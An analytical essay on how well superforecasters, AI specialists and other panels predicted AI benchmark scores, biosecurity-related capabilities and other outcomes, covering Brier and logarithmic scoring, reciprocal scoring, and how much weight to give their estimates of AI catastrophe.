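*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts after the second deadline, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's range now included the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far above the range. Some of the MMLU error was avoidable, since Hypermind's median was at one point 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated combining the strengths of two existing models would already give.

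He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI specialists, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking covered only two questions, and he was grading his own forecasts along with the others. The XPT had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he judged its participants partly by how far their forecasts were from Metaculus's newer ones. That made his ranking of the XPT groups provisional, though the later results on AI agree with it.

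The exercise also exposed two problems that a client can deal with in advance. One forecaster, who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT, declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. A client should ask panellists whether they have confidential information about unreleased models, and what they are free to do with it. The second problem was uncertainty about whether systems could use tools. Soon after the second deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. Readers of Steinhardt's results disagreed about whether that should count, and the score differs by almost 15 percentage points depending on whether it does.

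### Superforecasters and specialists on the same questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers all 38, which include questions on energy and weapons as well as AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to four AI outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

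| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The percentages for the three test scores are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated group's percentages should average about 50% over many questions, because results should land above the middle of its range as often as below it. The specialists averaged 30% on the three tests, and the superforecasters averaged 12%.

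Luck can have a large effect on results from only three questions. If the three results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 30% or less about 12% of the time, and 12% or less under 1% of the time. If the results were perfectly correlated, those chances would be 30% and 12%. The true chances are probably in between, since the same language models drove progress on all three tests. The specialists' errors were therefore fairly ordinary, while the superforecasters' are harder to attribute to bad luck.

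The superforecasters had some warning that AI might progress faster than expected. One XPT participant cited the first Hypermind results as a reason not to underestimate future progress. The written reasons that Hadshar collects include the observation that AI research had often reached milestones sooner than people expected. But when superforecasters first answered the MATH question, they gave a 95% chance that the score in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

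A client can reduce this error by giving every forecaster the latest scores and reopening the questions when an important model comes out. These steps would not have eliminated it, because the superforecasters still gave the MATH outcome less than a 10% chance after they had time to learn about Minerva.

One reason for their caution may be that they expected spending to grow slowly. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters put the cost of the largest training run at $35 million, and the tournament's experts in all fields put it at $60 million. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's model used 34% to 91.4%. Over ten years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by about 3, and growth of 34% multiplies it by about 19.

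Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting costs. Some also expected better algorithms to offset the cost of larger models. Anyone who expected spending to grow so slowly had good reason to expect slow progress on tests too. The institute's summary of the settled questions gives no result for training costs, so these figures help explain the test forecasts but aren't part of the scored record.

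### What the olympiad forecasts cost

The superforecasters' 2.3% and the specialists' 8.6% for olympiad gold were both bad forecasts, and rounding them to 2% and 9% makes the scores easy to compare. On the 0 to 1 Brier scale, they are:

- (1 − 0.02)² = 0.9604 for the 2% forecast
- (1 − 0.09)² = 0.8281 for the 9% forecast.

The 9% forecast is better than the 2% forecast by 0.132.

If no AI had won gold, the scores would have been 0.02² = 0.0004 and 0.09² = 0.0081, and the 2% forecast would have been better by 0.0077. The 9% forecast's advantage on one event that happens therefore offsets its disadvantage on about 17 that don't. A forecaster who says 9% on every such question will score better than one who says 2% if the share of events that happen is above 5.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

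This arithmetic matters to a client who is buying warnings about unlikely events. A panel that gives every surprising outcome a 2% chance will have excellent scores for years, then lose most of its advantage when one of them happens.

The Brier score also does little to separate a low forecast from an extremely low one. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.02% scores 0.9996, only 0.04 worse than a forecast of 2%, even though it gave the event a hundredth of the chance. A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more clearly, with a penalty of 3.9 for the 2% forecast and 8.5 for the 0.02% forecast. A client who mainly cares about rare disasters should ask for both scores.

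The three benchmark percentages shouldn't go into the same calculation. Their thresholds are the scores that AI reached, so the answer to whether AI scored at least that much is always "yes", and the forecaster who gave the highest probability would always rank first.

### Why the groups tied overall

Across all settled questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that was not statistically significant. Specialists were more accurate on AI, but this lead disappeared in the overall results because they did no better, or did worse, on other questions.

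Climate technology was one such subject, and there both groups expected too much progress.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The specialists were further off on both measures. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. AI progressed faster than either group expected, and climate technology progressed more slowly.

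This complicates the case for trusting AI specialists because of their results on benchmark questions. They may have understood AI better, or they may share a general optimism about their own field that was right for AI but would have been wrong for other fields. The AI and climate specialists were different people, so the tournament can't separate these explanations. A client could learn more by asking AI specialists about AI products or methods that people expected to succeed but that later disappointed.

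Simple rules also did well. The typical individual forecaster failed to beat either predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favours such rules. But on MATH in 2022, the no-change rule would have predicted 6.9% and done even worse than Hypermind.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. A client should therefore ask for a plain extrapolation alongside the panel's forecast, and for the panel's reasons where the two differ. Skill still made a difference, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

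### A virology test that AI passed years early

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would gain abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments.

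Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, at least five years away. Within months, the institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. The participants probably also overestimated how long AI would take to gain another of the abilities, answering long questions about creating biological threats.

According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. The model also outperformed 94% of them on the same questions.

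FRI could have avoided some of this error by running the test on the latest models before the survey, since forecasters who don't know what AI can do today will struggle to predict when it will reach a given capability. It ran the comparison with virologists only after seeing how much the forecasts depended on it. Commissioning the measurement first costs more but gives the panel a better starting point.

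The missed date also mattered for the risk forecasts. The specialists' median chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Since o3 had done so, a client could reasonably have used the higher figure.

A later panel did not make that change. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters and specialists taken after the test result was public. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The panels may have had different members, so the comparison doesn't prove that anybody was inconsistent, but it is a reason to doubt that a conditional forecast shows what forecasters will believe once the condition comes true. A client who relies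 on one should ask the same people again afterwards.

### A laboratory trial that went the other way

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted how many participants would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus.

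| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity specialists' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate, but beginners with access to the models did no better than those without it.

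The results are equivalent to five successes among 76 people without the models and four among 77 with them. One more success in the second group would have nearly erased the difference. With so few successes, the 95% range for the true success rate with the models is about 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% is just above that range, and the virologists' 40% is far above it.

The virologists' errors were larger mainly because they expected beginners to do far better without AI. Their two medians differ by 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 8, so the two groups expected similar help from the models. Overestimating beginners may be common among people who have done a task for years and have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

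The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although superforecasters had the lowest medians in more than three-quarters of the samples that Parry and colleagues redrew from their data. One trial can't show that superforecasters predict practical effects better than specialists do, but this one is evidence against a simple rule that everyone underestimates AI.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They now expected 7% of beginners using 2026 language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Those forecasts could prove too conservative as newer models appear, as the ones for the virology test did.

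### Closer forecasts for 2025

Benchmark forecasts can be accurate. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to forecast several measures for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Most of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

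| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' reference score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (solving problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
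| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first two medians were almost exactly right. On OSWorld, the forecasters predicted about three-quarters of the actual improvement, and on Cybench a little over half. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted nearly twice the improvement that occurred. Even the RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks, because it covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and comes from one model, and an untested model might have scored higher.

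Expecting rapid AI progress does not seem to explain the forecasters' success, because those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no better than those who expected them later. The one-year horizon probably helped, although Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MATH over an even shorter period. It may have mattered more that forecasters in 2025 had a long run of results from which to judge how quickly scores rise.

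Some respondents underestimated the best published Cybench score because they expected developers to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, which might attract scrutiny. A forecast of the best published score is partly a forecast of what developers will choose to test and reveal. A client who only wants to know what AI can do should pay an independent group to run the test on a set date.

Revenue was the biggest underestimate in the survey. The starting figure was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains around 40% of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

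Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about skill, but these forecasts were less accurate than the near-perfect ones for RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

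Epoch AI cites the biological rating and the missed virology date as evidence that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. Active Site's trial measured that help directly and detected none, at least from the models of summer 2025. Both findings can be true because a company may raise a rating before it has proof that beginners can use the model's knowledge. Asking forecasters about a company's rating is therefore a poor substitute for asking them about the danger itself.

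### Forecasts still open in October 2026

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel, should eventually provide a much larger record. One of its questions asks for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the median forecasts as low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The question is useful because the forecasts differ enough that the result will clearly favour some panellists over others.

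The panel's median dates for eight-hour software tasks, 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among specialists, have not yet arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute based the question on METR's time-horizon benchmark. An early result could show that both groups were too cautious, but only a date close to one group's median would give much evidence of which group forecasts better.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes problems with two forecasts that its writer, who follows AI full-time, made for the year. In mid-January, the writer predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast looked clearly too low. The writer also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and later thought that it had, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous, which made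 the question hard to settle.

FutureSearch's forecasters took part in the timelines work for AI 2027, the scenario in which AI systems become superhuman coders in 2027. As of October 2026, those forecasts are still open, so they have no accuracy score. The lead forecasters' later changes to their AGI dates show that they respond to news, but a revision doesn't count as a hit or a miss.

The next large group of XPT questions settles in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the scores will be almost the same as in the olympiad example. The XPT's question about when a system will pass a Turing test and three other tests could settle at any time. The superforecasters' 90% range starts in 2035 and the specialists' in 2029, so a system that arrived in 2030 would be early but within the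 specialists' range, and a serious miss for the superforecasters.

### From test scores to catastrophe

Benchmark results mainly test judgments about how soon AI will become capable, and revising those judgments can have little effect on a risk estimate. Good Judgment's panel, for example, gave a final median of 1% for a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 and an 80% chance that the necessary systems would be feasible by then. Raising the 80% to 100%, with everything else unchanged, would raise the 1% only to 1.25%.

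The effect is larger for the XPT's superforecasters, whose estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. That higher estimate was still only a sixth of the specialists', so most of the disagreement about danger would remain even if the benchmark errors mean that superforecasters were completely wrong about when AGI will arrive.

If superforecasters rely too heavily on the past when predicting test scores, they may do the same when predicting whether people can control powerful AI. But the same caution brought them closer to the truth on carbon capture and the laboratory trial. A client could reasonably adjust the superforecasters' predictions of AI capabilities upward, but these results don't justify multiplying their catastrophe estimates by the same factor.

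FRI checked whether XPT participants who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That is only weak evidence that skill and worry are unrelated. With about 169 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which makes any real correlation look smaller. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. The settled questions also covered several subjects, so a person's score may be a poor measure of how well they understand AI.

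None of the settled questions tests the later steps on which Good Judgment's panel and Carlsmith disagreed most, such as whether people would regain control after AI had caused enormous damage. A client could get closer to those steps by asking about smaller failures, such as how many days a company will take to withdraw a model after a serious incident, whether the same fault will recur within a year, and whether outside testers will find it before users do. Such questions would settle quickly and test the belief that society corrects its mistakes, which matters more to the sceptics' case than how well AI scores in mathematics.

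Years without a catastrophe also will not settle whether the superforecasters or the specialists are more accurate. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and its specialists gave 0.35%. If none happens, the superforecasters' Brier score will be better by about 0.00001. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then have reason to trust the superforecasters only about 0.3% more.

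## How much weight to give generalists on events without precedent

A client who gets a 1% probability of an unprecedented event from superforecasters and 5% from a specialist can't wait for the outcome before deciding whom to trust. One reason to trust the superforecasters is that people often take up work on AI risk because they already worry about AI, while superforecasters earn their title by forecasting accurately on many subjects. One reason to doubt them is that they earned it on short-range questions about familiar kinds of events. Some critics think neither group's number should guide policy.

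### Why waiting settles little

Good Judgment's final panel gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and Carlsmith's original report gave 5%. If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, that outcome will have been only 1.04 times as likely under the panel's forecast as under Carlsmith's (99% against 95%). A client who had thought the two equally likely to be right would move from 50% to 51% confidence in the panel. Reaching 95% would take 72 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts, all ending without a catastrophe.

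A catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by five to one, but it might leave nobody to use the information.

Events on the way to a catastrophe are much stronger evidence. Assuming that the earlier steps of Carlsmith's argument hold, the panel gave a 25% chance of a trillion dollars of damage and Carlsmith gave 65%. If those steps hold, damage on that scale would favour Carlsmith by 2.6 to 1, and its absence would favour the panel by 0.75 to 0.35, or 2.1 to 1. Its absence would be as strong a piece of evidence as reaching 2070 without a catastrophe about 18 times, but the damage question also runs to 2070.

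### Clancy's reasons for preferring superforecasters

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) weighs the income and health that faster science brings against the danger that it also brings engineered pandemics sooner. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, took his estimates of the danger from the XPT. Superforecasters and biosecurity specialists had answered the same questions there, so he needed to choose between the two groups for his cost-benefit model.

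| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Implied extinction risk per year once such pandemics are possible | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Faster science does net harm if humanity's long-run future is worth more than | 20,000 to 100,000 years of today's global welfare | 100 to 500 years of today's global welfare |

For deaths short of extinction, faster science is worthwhile whichever group's estimate is used. The specialists' estimate is 18 times the superforecasters', but both are well below the break-even level. For extinction, the choice of group can reverse the conclusion. Clancy prefers the superforecasters for three reasons.

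Forecasters with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted others' forecasts well, tended to give lower estimates of risk, and not only for AI. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were probably the less worried ones.

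Some of this pattern could be an effect of the scale. If a group's median is 1% and people tend to assume others agree with them, someone who believes 0.1% will guess the median wrong by 0.9 percentage points, and someone who believes 20% will be off by 19. If the score measures distance in percentage points, people with low forecasts will seem to understand others better even if they don't.

Clancy also sees signs of general pessimism unrelated to AI. The XPT asked how likely it was that natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of respondents most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Those figures imply one such disaster about every 55,000 years and every 780,000 years, respectively. AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so at least one group's general outlook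 seems to be affecting its estimates.

The correlation doesn't show which group is biased, but Clancy argues that the specialists are more likely to be. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes have a reason to make a career of studying them, but he can't think of a similar reason for people who are too optimistic about them to take up forecasting and do well at it. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general also lose points when events go badly, while specialists may never be corrected in this way.

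This is a good argument, but scoring corrects optimism about ordinary events much better than optimism about rare disasters. As the olympiad example showed, a forecaster who underestimates the chance of every surprise can keep an excellent score for years. Panels of generalists can also attract worried volunteers, as may have happened at Samotsvety.

Clancy's last reason is specialists' record on questions that have since been resolved. He cites a 2023 survey by Rhys, in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters gave better ranges. He also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.23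 attacks, their midpoints to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4, while Clancy counts one attack that took place.

If the attacks were independent, the low estimates would imply a 36% chance of exactly one attack and the midpoints an 18% chance, so the result favours the low estimates by about two to one. This is relevant because the XPT superforecasters' median was close to the low end of the specialists' range. However, no superforecasters took part in Ackerman's study, and Clancy himself calls the evidence scant.

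He ends up about 75% confident that the superforecasters are right. A client might take this as permission to use their number and forget the other one, which would be a mistake. If there is a 75% chance that the annual risk is 0.00016% and a 25% chance that it is 0.023%, the expected risk is

0.75 × 0.00016% + 0.25 × 0.023% ≈ 0.006%.

This is 36 times the superforecasters' estimate and about a quarter of the specialists'. By rough scaling, faster science would then do net harm if the future were worth more than about 400 to 2,000 years of today's welfare. Clancy doesn't make this calculation. He distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience, and thinks funders should usually pursue faster science and lower risks as separate goals. But anyone who puts the groups' numbers into a model needs to average the risks, because using only the more credible group's number leaves out most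 of the expected danger.

### How large the generalists' advantage is

Clancy's preference would be easier to defend if superforecasters had beaten specialists by a wide margin elsewhere. For *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, looked for every study that compared the two. They are 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that good forecasters beat simple models. But they found surprisingly few comparisons with experts, and many had problems, such as too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. Yagudin co-founded Samotsvety, so his doubts about the generalists' advantage go against his own interest.

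Leech and Yagudin trace the Good Judgment Project's often-quoted 30% advantage over intelligence analysts to a study by Goldstein and colleagues. The researchers chose the method for pooling the project's forecasts after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2% of it. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse. In a later essay for the Institute for Progress, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the advantage at 10% in a fair comparison, which was not statistically significant.

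Even this comparison may not have tested expertise. As one reader pointed out, analysts tend to specialise, and outsiders don't know whether they answered questions in their own fields. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, objected that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters. But the company acknowledges in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

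Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It covered 217 questions about infectious diseases, and the experienced forecasters did about 3% better. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most experts.

A 3% advantage on disease questions is far too small to justify dismissing an estimate of AI risk because it came from a specialist. It also doesn't justify favoring specialists over generalists. Leech and Yagudin suspect that expertise may help more in machine learning than in other subjects, but they give that only a 40% probability. They would look for AI professionals who like forecasting, which fits the results of the disease study.

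Another advantage of generalists, whatever their average accuracy, is that a client can look up which of them forecast best, while an expert's reputation may rest on publications and job titles. Leech and Yagudin point out that the client may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. This matters less for long-range AI questions, because nobody has scores on them. FRI's chief executive writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that typical experts and superforecasters have both been underwhelming on AI capabilities, and that FRI is using LEAP to identify the best individual AI forecasters.

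### Doubts about carrying the skill over

Superforecasters' records come from short-range questions with regular feedback. Even on such questions, people with better information could be ahead of generalists. American intelligence began warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in early December 2021. On Metaculus, the combined forecast was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, and it reached 70% only on 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. Metaculus did respectably compared with the commentators who said there would be no invasion, but much of that performance came from updating, which a one-off estimate about 2070 does not include.

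Superforecasters usually start by finding a reference class, so the lack of a suitable one is a deeper problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from past deaths caused by AI, as analysts have done with terrorist attacks. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any result would describe today's systems rather than the ones that worry people. A forecaster can instead use past technologies, or species displaced by more capable species, but as FRI's sceptics and concerned participants found, that choice largely determines the forecast.

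The best reply is that specialists have the same problem. Starting from a base rate at least forces forecasters to say which past events seem relevant, so others can challenge the choice. This supports asking generalists for their reasoning much more than it supports trusting their final forecasts.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, considers the superforecasters' 2022 timelines weak evidence, for several reasons:

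- They made the forecasts before ChatGPT and the reasoning models that followed it.
- Their forecasts of computing power for AI were very wrong.
- They didn't seem to know much about AI.
- They had earned their status by forecasting near-term political events, a skill that may not carry over to a new technology decades ahead.

He doesn't defer to published AI researchers either, because he sees research and forecasting as different skills.

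The first objection is now much weaker for timelines, because by 2026 superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than specialists did. It still applies to the estimates of extinction risk, which FRI's 2026 results don't update. The errors about computing power are a good reason to discount forecasts of AI's capabilities, but most of the gap on extinction remained when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain that remaining gap, because the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after long study.

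Todd's point about political forecasting can partly support the generalists. Whether a misaligned AI could take permanent control depends on what the system can do and on how quickly governments, companies and armies respond. Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have spent years making scored predictions about how institutions behave under pressure.

Carlsmith had to decide how much to defer to generalists when Good Judgment's panel put the probability of the catastrophe he had described at 1%. He moved somewhat towards the panel's estimate, but not heavily, and gave three reasons for not moving further. The arguments in the written reviews hadn't persuaded him. He was unsure how much to defer to numbers without good arguments behind them, especially on long-term questions. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

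The last reason is sound if he had expected the panel to say 1%, because a forecast he expected shouldn't change his view. But the allowance is only useful if he made it before seeing the result, so a client with a strong opinion should first write down what they expect a panel to say and how they would respond to a higher or lower number.

His first reason would be more convincing if he had no stake in the dispute. People with firm views usually find the arguments against them unpersuasive, and a client commissions an outside panel partly to correct for that. The same objection applies to superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report and were unmoved. His second reason is harder to answer, because the panel has no track record on unprecedented events. It justifies limiting the weight given to the panel's number, but not ignoring it.

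The averaging rule also matters. If a client starts at 10% and gives a panel's 1% a quarter of the weight, averaging the probabilities gives 7.8%, while taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds gives 5.7%.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, is meant to make up for the missing track record by giving forecasters an immediate reason to work hard. In the original design, organisers divide people with good records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

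Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could settle on more than one answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing alone. But if one of them always does the serious work and the other two know it, only 500 million can win, so everyone has a reason to do the work.

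In their fuller model, a forecaster wants to be close both to the truth, *θ*, and to the other forecasters' average, *m*. If *α* is how much the truth matters to the forecaster and *π* is the size of the prize for matching, the best forecast is

*f* = (*α* × best guess of *θ* + *π* × best guess of *m*)/(*α* + *π*).

If each forecaster's information is an independent and unbiased reading of the truth, the best guess of *m* is also the best guess of *θ*, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate of *θ*. But if they have all read the same slanted report, trying to match each other reproduces its slant.

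To test the method, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to be rewarded for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or at random. In early June 2021, the participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The scores below are errors relative to the average of the random-reward group, and lower is better.

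| Group | Median score, best guesses | Median score, full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters, rewarded for accuracy | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Rewarding matching worked as well as rewarding accuracy directly for best guesses, but slightly worse for full ranges, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03). Both groups beat the people rewarded at random. The result is encouraging, but the questions settled within four weeks and everyone could look up recent values. It shows that the prize makes people try harder when effort leads to the truth, whereas more effort on AI catastrophe may only produce more arguments.

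In a second study, the researchers had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, and the researchers think the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the prize rewards agreement, so agreement alone can't show that the teams were accurate.

The worry about conformity is clearest when forecasters can see a published number. If an earlier panel's median was 1% and a forecaster's own research points to 5%, a forecaster who trusts the two equally will believe 3%. If the others also settle halfway between the published 1% and their own research, the forecaster should expect their median to be 2%, and will say 2% to win the prize. But the others can reason the same way, which lowers the expected median to 1.5%, then 1.25%, and eventually 1%. If people care only about the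 prize, everyone ends up repeating the published number. If they care equally about the prize and the truth, this forecaster says about 2.3%.

Because the XPT's medians are now public, forecasters in later tournaments who are rewarded for predicting the group median can repeat the published figures instead of giving their own views. The XPT reduced this problem by asking separately for each person's own forecast. A forecaster could give 3% as their own forecast and still predict a median of 1%, though that long-range forecast earned no prize for accuracy.

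Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may ignore information they expect the other group to miss. They recommend large teams that share what they find. If each person has a 10% chance of finding some obscure but important fact, a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance of missing it. A panel of eight, the size of Samotsvety's in 2023, has a 43% chance. The method is therefore least suitable for the small panels that most clients can afford.

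### Whether policy should use these probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think governments should ignore both groups' estimates of existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first two are to base it on past cases, as insurers do, or on a trustworthy theory. Scientists have both for asteroids, since they can count small impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, which is all that remains without past cases or a theory, and the usual reason to trust that judgment is a track record.

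Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could justify trust in estimates this small. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1% and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling them apart would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

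Those numbers are so high because the forecasters answer different sets of questions, so luck affects their scores independently. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned such an event. Even 1,000 is far more than the 38 questions settled in the XPT by mid-2025, so the practical conclusion holds. With a very large, shared set of questions about unlikely events, it might eventually be possible to identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks, at least on ordinary subjects.

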